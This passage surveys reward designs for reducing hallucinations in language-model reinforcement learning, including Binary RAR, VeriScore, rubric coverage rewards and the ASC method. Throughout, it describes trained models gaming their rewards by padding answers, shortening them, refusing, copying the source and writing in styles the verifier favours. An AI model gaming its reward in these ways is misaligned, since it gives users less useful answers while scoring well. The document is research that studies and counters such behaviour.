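Each step in producing fine-grained labels adds work and errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues skip most of these steps with Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), which gives a reward of 1 if a single check of the whole response finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Their experiments provide the strongest case for keeping the reward at response level.

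### One check per response

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google using the response already in the dataset, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three pages. During training, the model writes eight responses to each prompt. For each response, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and Qwen3-32B, a larger model, checks the response against them.

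This check is lenient because the verifier's instructions don't count omissions, or claims that the passages don't mention, as errors. An invented detail about an obscure person may therefore pass. But if the search finds nothing useful, all eight responses pass and their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. A reward based on the share of supported claims would penalise true claims in that case.

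The leniency also makes an all-or-nothing reward workable on long answers. In the earlier ten-sentence example, about 40% of groups of eight gave no signal because every response contained an error. Yuan, Nian and colleagues object to binary rewards for the same reason on any task where a model can't reliably get every required part right at once. But if the verifier finds a contradiction in only 3% of claims, and these are independent, an answer with 30 claims passes about 40% of the time, and nearly every group of eight contains both passes and failures.

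### Padding, doubtful claims and drift

A proportional reward, equal to the share of claims that are supported, lets a model raise its score on a flawed answer by either removing errors or padding. If one of ten claims is false, the reward is 0.90. Removing the false claim raises it to 1, while adding ten true but pointless claims raises it to 0.95, half the gain. Padding doesn't raise an all-or-nothing reward, because the answer still contains a false claim.

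However, the all-or-nothing reward penalises doubtful claims much more heavily than a proportional reward does. If a model adds a claim with a 90% chance of being true to ten correct ones, the expected proportional reward falls from 1 to 0.991, while the expected all-or-nothing reward falls to 0.90 if the verifier catches every error. The all-or-nothing reward itself doesn't favour detail, so a model could raise its score by saying very little.

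Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent this. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The exact solution is the relation from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

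$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a binary reward, the exponential has only two values, so two responses that both pass keep the same relative frequency as in the original model, whatever their style or level of detail. With a proportional reward and $\beta=0.001$, padding that raises a response's reward from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies its relative frequency by $e^{50}$. Real training stops long before reaching this solution, and GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula only indicates which way each reward pushes the model. The formula also doesn't rule out a shift toward shorter answers under the binary reward, since answers with fewer claims pass more often.

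With the penalty set to $\beta=0.001$, one model learned to write brief, uninformative answers that rarely contained errors, and its score on general instructions fell. With $\beta=0.003$, it kept both its accuracy gains and its general quality. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so this test probably used the smaller model. The penalty apparently has to be tuned for each model.

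### Results on Qwen3-8B

The first two columns of figures give hallucination rates, so lower is better. For long answers, the rate is the average share of wrong or unsupported claims on two sets of questions. For short answers, it is the share of questions answered incorrectly. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to a standard one, corrected for length. The last column averages AlpacaEval with nine other tests of general ability.

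| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, judge's score for quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

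Binary RAR reduced hallucination the most and almost fully preserved the AlpacaEval score, which fell by more than 12 points with the VeriScore reward. On biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction came from incorrect claims. Fine-grained methods are designed to produce this selective change, but Binary RAR achieved it with a reward that did not identify which claims were wrong.

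Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore on long answers is small and uneven. Its hallucination rate on biographies was 45.8%, against 51.7% for VeriScore, but the two were almost equal (29.2% and 29.5%) on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other topics. The overall lead was larger on Qwen3-4B (37.7% against 46.9%). The large lead on short answers is partly due to answers of "I don't know", which contradict nothing and so earn the full reward.

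Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, under a rule that ended training when any general test score fell by more than 10%. Those tests therefore influenced the choice of checkpoint as well as the results. More training might have lowered VeriScore's hallucination rate further, but also reduced quality further. But the evaluation method should have favoured VeriScore, because both check whether evidence supports each claim, whereas Binary RAR penalises only contradictions.

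Checking the whole response at once also made Binary RAR two to four times faster than the VeriScore reward, depending on the length of the responses. But Chen and colleagues at Meta sped up claim-level checking by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time per response from about two minutes to less than five seconds, though their checking system used 32 high-end graphics processors.

### What the proportional baseline left out

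The VeriScore baseline follows the Meta group's work but includes only part of their reward. If a response makes $T$ claims and evidence supports $F$ of them, the full reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer}]$$

and a response in the wrong format gets −1. In order, the terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The extra 1 in the denominator already discourages very short answers, since a single correct claim scores 0.5 and twenty correct claims score 0.95.

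The Meta group varied the weights while training Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
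| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

With precision alone, the model became more accurate, but its win rate with the judge fell. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, yet lowered the win rate further, because the model filled its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant. The relevance term corrected most of this, raising the win rate by almost 11 points while lowering precision by 1.6 points. The group's main model therefore uses precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to 0.

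Chen, Asai and colleagues' baseline rewarded only precision, the share of supported claims, without the relevance bonus, the detail term or the extra 1 in the denominator. Its fall on AlpacaEval would be expected from the Meta group's experiments, since it had no relevance term. The comparison shows that Binary RAR is better than precision alone, but not that it is better than the full reward. Binary RAR still has the advantage that it preserved answer quality without a second judge or extra weights to tune.

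### Other shapes for the reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested three rewards that lie between the two. All three gave a worse balance of accuracy and general quality than Binary RAR.

The first reward converted VeriScore into a pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50% supported claims. An answer with 9 unsupported claims out of 20 would still pass, so this reward is binary but far from all-or-nothing. The second reward was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, which removes the penalty for missing evidence. The model raised its score by making correct but less relevant statements, as expected from the padding arithmetic. This suggests that VeriScore's treatment of claims without evidence is not the only source of its problems.

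The third comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward's shape, because it used the same documents and verifier but replaced the binary verdict with a rating from 0 to 10. The rating reflected how confident the verifier was that the response contained an error, with lower ratings for greater confidence. A response was supposed to get 3 or 4 for one clear contradiction and 0 to 2 for several. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. A binary verdict leaves less room for this, since a change of style helps only if it turns a fail into a pass.

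None of these tests combined claim-by-claim checking with an all-or-nothing reward, so it is unclear how much of Binary RAR's advantage comes from making the reward all-or-nothing and how much from checking the response as a whole.

*OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), a paper on image generation, proposes giving partial credit by splitting a request into yes-or-no questions about its requirements and using the share answered "yes" as the reward. But the requirements in an image request are fixed, so a model can't raise its score by adding easy ones, the way it can by adding easy claims to a biography.

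### Independent reruns

*Only Say What You Know* compared training with a VeriScore reward to training with Binary RAR on four models, and found little difference. The scores below are VeriScore $F_1$, averaged over five sets of long-answer questions. The last column shows CASS, the paper's own supervised method.

| Model | No training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | CASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
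| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward was consistently better, and the gap between them was never more than 0.7 points. On Qwen3-8B, neither noticeably improved on the untrained model. That is surprising for Binary RAR, since removing false claims while keeping true ones should raise $F_1$. On biographies, where the original experiment found the greatest change, the score rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. Differences in training data or tuning may explain some of this. The metric also ignores relevance, so the rerun doesn't test Binary RAR's main advantage, which was in general answer quality.

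CASS, the method described in *Only Say What You Know*, uses finer labels. A claim checker marks each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to keep only the reliable content. The model then learns by imitation to produce both the marks and the revised answer. CASS outperformed both rewards by more than three points on every model. However, it is supervised training on text that a stronger model edited, so the result does not show what token-level credit would achieve in reinforcement learning.

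Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tested the Meta group's reward in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods and evaluated them on a common benchmark. With two exceptions on long answers, none was significantly better than the model without this retraining. In a separate run that followed the Meta group's setup, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. That run used a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added parameters, so it is weak evidence of how the method performs at full scale.

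Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with the Meta reward, which suggests that a relevance bonus does not fully prevent padding. Other methods also produced padding. When irrelevant claims were removed from the scoring, measured precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. The reproduction did not favour finer-grained credit either. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with FactAlign, Huang and Chen's sentence-level method, but without the general preference data, its $F_1$ fell by 2.6 points. The checkpoint that Huang and Chen had released did improve on its starting model.

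### Claim comparison in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports an experiment with long image captions in which detailed judgement did better than an overall score, even though both produced a single reward per response. For the detailed judgement, a judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compares the trained model's caption with a reference caption and lists their differences. It then checks each difference against the image and records any error in either caption, including omissions, with a severity weight of 1, 1.25 or 1.6.

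Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the total weight of the model's errors and $E_B$ that of the reference's errors. The experiment tests two rewards:

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{E_A-E_B}{1.6\,D},\qquad R_{\mathrm{actor}}=1-\frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}$$

The fraction in the first formula is limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose the captions differ on four points, the model makes one severe and one mild error, and the reference makes one mild error. Then $E_A=2.6$ and $E_B=1$, so the relative reward is 0.375 and the actor-only reward is 0.59. GRPO applies whichever reward is chosen to the whole caption.

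The baselines used the same judge, training images and starting model, but the judge gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10. These models soon hallucinated less, largely by writing shorter captions that left out more of the image. On a public test of how accurately and completely captions cover details such as objects, colours and text, the starting model scored 69.5. Training on the overall score lowered this to 67.9 when the judge saw a reference caption and 65.8 when it did not. Training on the relative reward raised it to 71.5, and training on the actor-only reward lowered it slightly to 69.3.

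Separate error records also let a developer adjust the balance between hallucinations and missing facts. With equal severity weights, captions trained with the relative reward averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, they averaged 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 missing facts.

Gemini wrote the reference captions, supplied the rewards and counted the hallucinations, so the results may partly reflect its preferences. Three experts who checked about 300 of its labels agreed with 87% of them. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeated the evaluation, its counts per caption correlated only moderately with Gemini's for hallucinations (0.54) and weakly for missing facts (0.33).

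This may be consistent with the finding of Chen, Asai and colleagues that a whole-response check did better than a claim-by-claim reward. Their check looked for contradictions, which is very different from giving an overall score from 0 to 10. Ratings on such a scale did badly in their experiments too, whether for quality or for factual accuracy. *ClaimDiff-RL* did not test an all-or-nothing reward, and its claim-based rewards count omissions as errors, which VeriScore does not. The two sets of results are compatible if what matters is a clear criterion that a model cannot satisfy by padding its response or staying silent.

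### Reward shape and the location of credit

Most of these experiments vary how a verifier judges the response or how its verdicts are converted into a reward, but not which tokens receive that reward.

| Method | Unit of judgement | Shape of the reward | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | Whole response | All or nothing | Every token |
| VeriScore baseline | Claim | Share supported | Every token |
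| Meta group's reward | Claim, plus a judge for relevance | Share supported, plus bonuses | Every token |
| ClaimDiff-RL | Difference between captions | Weighted share of errors | Every token |
| BALTO | Claim, then wrong words | Penalty balanced by credit | Selected tokens |

Binary RAR and VeriScore both assign one reward to the whole response, so Binary RAR's success over VeriScore is not evidence against fine-grained credit assignment. Both rely on averaging over many samples to separate true statements from false ones. The result shows that averaging can work well enough that most of the claims removed are false, and that a finely judged reward can do worse than a coarsely judged one if the model can exploit the finely judged reward.

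The experiments on BALTO vary where credit is assigned. On Qwen3-8B, token-level credit did better than both response-level rewards, and the all-or-nothing reward did slightly worse than the proportional one. Several differences could explain why the order of the two response-level rewards reversed. Li and colleagues used a stricter verifier that also rejects unsupported claims, and the GRPO objective they give has no penalty for drift. Their measure of informativeness counts false claims as well as true ones, so a biography that went from 30 claims to 14 would score lower even if it kept every correct claim.

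No published study appears to have compared token-level credit with Binary RAR. Such a test need not take much extra work, because the Binary RAR verifier already outputs a description of the contradiction when it fails a response. A researcher could keep the same documents, verifier and drift penalty, but penalize only the words involved in that contradiction. This would miss some false claims, since the verifier may identify only one of several errors in a response, but it would change where credit is assigned while keeping the same source of verdicts.

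## What models give up when unsupported claims are penalised

Credit assignment determines which words a penalty affects, but not what an answer should contain. Suppose a tenant gives a model a lease and asks when it ends and what it costs to leave early. The model's answer makes six claims: the flat is in Leeds, the rent is due monthly, the term is two years, the lease ends on 31 March 2027, leaving early takes two months' notice, and the fee for leaving early is £900. The last claim is false because the lease sets the fee at £600. The other five are true, so the answer's factual precision is 83%.

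If the model deletes the three claims it is least sure of (the end date, the notice and the fee), precision rises to 100%, but the answer no longer contains either thing the tenant asked for. Penalising only the token "£900" doesn't prevent this, because the model can avoid the penalty either by writing £600 or by leaving out the fee. BALTO's balanced credit removes the incentive to add claims for their own sake, but it has no term for a missing claim either.

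Deleting claims is only one way to raise a score without improving the answer.

| Shortcut | In the lease example | Reward that invites it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | Keep only the three safest claims | Share of claims supported, or all-or-nothing |
| Refusal | "I can't tell from this document." | Any rule that treats an answer without claims as free of errors |
| Safe generality | "The lease has an end date." | Support for each sentence, however little it tells the reader |
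| Padding | Add the landlord's name and the number of rooms | Share of claims supported, or a bonus for each supported claim |
| Copying | Reproduce whole clauses of the lease | Share of sentences that the source supports |

### Shorter answers and refusals

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed the first two shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with GRPO. For long answers, a judge model checks every claim against reference text, and the main reward is 1 only if the text supports all of them. A sufficient but bare answer loses 0.2, while a comprehensive one loses nothing.

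That deduction is too small to stop models from leaving out detail. A bare answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8, so a comprehensive answer earns more on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of being wholly correct. Ten extra claims, each with a 97% chance of passing, lower that chance to 74%.

The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. The numbers of correct and incorrect claims follow from the published claim counts and accuracies.

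| Test | Answers with every claim correct | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (supplied documents) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (general topics) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

When given documents, Wang and colleagues' model lost almost half of its correct claims to remove about one incorrect claim per answer. Mask-DPO also lost correct facts on biographies, so the problem isn't specific to rewards on whole responses. However, Binary RAR, which also uses an all-or-nothing reward, kept nearly all its correct claims on biographies. Unlike Binary RAR, Wang and colleagues' method penalised claims that the documents don't mention and used no drift penalty. Either difference could explain the loss of detail.

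Refusals inflate the result on biographies. Wang and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these requests. The paper's measure counts an answer with no claims as fully correct, so refusals could account for about 30 of the 44 points. The remaining 14 points still exceed the 5% scored before training.

They attribute the refusals to training on short questions, where a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Under this rule, refusing earns more on average only when the chance of a correct answer is below 10%. In the first 40 training steps, MiMo's rate of wrong answers on trivia questions dropped steeply because it refused more often, while its accuracy barely rose. Refusal also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to admit when it didn't know. When the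 test prompts left this instruction out, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

Two attempts to restore detail had mixed results. The first added a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this did not raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter and more accurate answers. The second added a bonus based on the number of claims, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

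### Checking the reasoning as well

Wang and colleagues also tried checking the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Checking every claim in the reasoning improved results on tasks with supplied documents but worsened them on LongFact. The researchers suspect that the judge counted tentative steps, which the model later corrected, as false claims.

A lighter version checked only a short summary of the reasoning. On FACTS Grounding and LongFact, its claim accuracy was within 1.4 points of that from training on the answer alone. On biographies, it was much higher for Qwen (75.7% against 52.2%) but lower for MiMo (27.2% against 32.7%). The biography results are weak evidence in either direction because they cover only 100 biographies.

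*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* reports a clearer benefit from step-level rewards for small models that answer questions from supplied text. It also found that GRPO with rewards for the final answer alone made unfaithful reasoning more common in responses with correct answers. In such tasks, a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so checking the steps adds information. Checking the reasoning added less for long answers, perhaps because the judge can already check many claims in the answer itself.

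### Specifying what an answer should cover

The length of an answer and its number of correct claims don't show whether it is useful. Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model with DPO on pairs of similar length, ranked by precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 25.7, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length to its factuality reward. These terms discourage padding, but they don't identify which facts are missing.

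Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead write a rubric for each question, a checklist of up to 25 key points that a good answer should include. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list, and a third model merges them and marks each point as required or optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

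$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,r_c/r_t & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\ 0.8+0.2\,o_c/o_t & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

or 0.8 if it covers every required point and there are no optional ones. In the lease example, the end date and the fee would be required and the notice period optional. An answer with only the end date scores 0.4, one with both required points 0.8, and one with all three 1. The answer that reached 100% precision by deleting claims scores 0.

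They trained two models with five rewards built from four quantities. $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, $C$ is coverage, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The second reward in the table adapts the Meta group's reward. Each cell gives the share of fully supported answers, then coverage, both on FACTS Grounding and averaged over two judges.

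| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44%, 60% | 37%, 62% |
| $G$ | 81%, 43% | 76%, 42% |
| $G+0.1\log(1+F)+0.1P$ | 71%, 55% | 65%, 32% |
| $0.5G+0.5C$ | 61%, 72% | 78%, 73% |
| $0.5G+0.4C+0.1P$ | 58%, 75% | 77%, 70% |
| $C$ | 25%, 85% | 29%, 86% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers from Qwen but cut coverage by about 17 points. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. In early runs that trained DeepSeek with the support-only reward, answers became much shorter within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answers too short to judge.

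The DeepSeek results on this test don't fit the consistent trade-off reported between support and coverage. The reward $0.5G+0.5C$ gave slightly more fully supported answers than the support-only reward $G$, and 31 points more coverage. It also did better on both measures for biographies written from a supplied article.

Part of the trade-off for Qwen also comes from the measure, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an unsupported sentence. Qwen's answers averaged 4.6 factual sentences with the support-only reward and 15.4 with the three-part reward. If errors were independent, the table would imply that about 8% of sentences were unsupported before training, 4.4% after training on support alone and 3.5% with the three-part reward. Errors in the same answer probably aren't independent, so these rates are rough, but they provide no evidence that rewarding coverage made individual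 sentences less reliable.

Qwen's published average coverage over four tests fell from 46% to 33% with the support-only reward, but this overstates the loss due to that reward. About 70% of the drop comes from biographies written from memory, where coverage fell sharply under every reward, even the one for coverage alone.

The coverage scores use the same kind of rubric as the training, so a model could raise them by learning what such rubrics usually contain. Creative writing is a more independent test, because a judge compares each text with one from a fixed model. The untrained Qwen won 20.8% of these comparisons. Training on factual support alone lowered its win rate to 10.8%, even though creative writing has little to do with facts. The three-part reward raised it to 29.2%, and coverage alone raised it to 37.6%.

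### Copying from the source

When a model answers from supplied passages, it can raise its factual score by repeating them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in exact matches of five or more words with the passages. If a share $\rho$ of sentences is copied, and the passages support a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of the others, the usual faithfulness reward is

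$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

In the RAGTruth collection, human annotators labelled 1.9% of copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. At these rates, a model that switched from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence would raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 without becoming more accurate in its own words.

With plain GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. The share of its text that was copied rose from 39% to 73%, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for containing the expected answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, while the reward rose to 98.9%. A penalty for drift kept copying at its original level but more than doubled refusals. A penalty for copying led the model to refuse 64.5% of the questions.

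Response-level credit does little to discourage copying. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences that received any update, 75.5% of the supported sentences in the models' own words, and 58.8% of the empty ones.

Rewarding each supported sentence separately doesn't solve this, because a copied sentence is usually supported too. Pham and colleagues therefore give credit only to sentences that pass three tests:

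- The sentence is not copied.
- It is not empty, which means that a checking model does not already accept it on the basis of the question alone. "The song was released" fails this test if the question is about a song.
- The checking model gives more than a 50% probability that the passages support it.

A sentence that passes every test gets a credit of $1-\ln p/\ln 0.5$, which rises with that probability $p$, so 0.7 gives 0.49 and 0.9 gives 0.85. A sentence that fails any test gets 0. The method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), then calculates GRPO's advantage for each sentence instead of each answer, comparing the sentence's credit with that of all the sentences in the eight answers to the same question. A sentence that fails a test therefore gets a negative advantage whenever any other sentence in those answers gets credit.

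The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five question sets. "Own sentences" are those the model did not copy. All the trained versions include a drift penalty.

| Training | Own sentences unsupported | Supported own sentences per answer | Text copied | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| GRPO | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 32% | 23% |
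| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 82% | 80% |
| Reward for each supported sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 26% | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% | 0.2% |

The model with the lowest error rate refuses four questions in five. ASC has the next lowest error rate and the most supported sentences. Across four models and the same five question sets, it lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of the model's own supported sentences by 46%. Two judge models rated its answers about equal to the original model's and higher than those of the other three methods. In answers from Llama 3.1 8B, human annotators also found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training with ASC, compared with 33.2% before.

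Pham and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of ASC's three sentence tests from that of its sentence-level credit. When they kept the three tests but applied one advantage to the whole answer, Qwen3.5-9B wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own (3.3 per answer), but about 4.0% of its own sentences were unsupported, compared with 2.9% under ASC. When they simply rewarded each supported sentence, keeping sentence-level credit but dropping the tests for copying and emptiness, the error rate was 3.1%, close to ASC's, but the model copied more and wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. In this experiment, the tests for copying and emptiness mainly preserved content, and sentence-level credit mainly reduced errors.

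ASC introduces its own bias, since it never rewards a refusal. The trained models answer more of the questions that the passages don't cover, and on those questions the judge preferred the original model's refusals. The copy test also checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase passes. For a lease or a statute, the reader may want an exact quotation.

### A penalty in a released model

The technical report *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Baichuan trained a publicly available medical model against hallucination. An earlier version had learned to score higher on medical rubrics by adding rare clinical details, which made errors more likely. The developers also found that simply penalising the share of false claims encouraged both padding and overly cautious answers, so they developed an alternative with three parts.

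First, they group claims with similar meanings and count each group once. Suppose one of five claims is false. Without grouping, restating a true claim in five new ways would cut the false share from 20% to 10%. With grouping, the share stays at 20%. Adding five different true claims would still cut it to 10%, so grouping removes the benefit of repetition but not of other padding.

Second, each group $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and with $b_k=1$ if the verifier refutes the claim or remains uncertain about it, the factuality reward is

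$$R_{\mathrm{fact}}=-\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The developers intend the weight to penalise errors in core diagnostic statements more heavily than errors in marginal ones. They set it to the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the response, which measures how directly the response states the claim. A trivial fact in its own sentence could therefore get a higher weight than a diagnosis inside a complicated sentence.

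Third, the penalty depends on how well the response does its medical task, as measured by a rubric reward $R_{\mathrm{task}}$ between 0 and 1:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{task}}+\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\mathrm{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right)R_{\mathrm{fact}}$$

Less than 1% of the penalty applies at a task reward of 0.75, half at 0.85 and 99% at 0.95. A model whose answers are still poor therefore can't gain by deleting useful content to avoid errors. But the gate can also give a better response a lower total reward. If 20% of the weighted claims are unsupported, a response with a task reward of 0.80 has a total reward of about 0.78, while one with a task reward of 0.90 has a total of about 0.72. Raising the task reward from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total whenever more than about 12% of the weighted claims are unsupported.

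With this training, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by about as much but severely lowered the medical score. The developers tested the three parts together, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also measured hallucinations with a version of the verifier used in training.

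In *Baichuan-M3*, the verifier judges single claims, but its verdicts enter one reward for the whole response. For consultations with several turns, the developers instead reduce the reward of any individual turn that repeats a question or creates a safety risk. A single penalty for repetition over the whole conversation had also cut repeated questions, but it made the consultation much less logical. The developers do not report a similar test for false claims.
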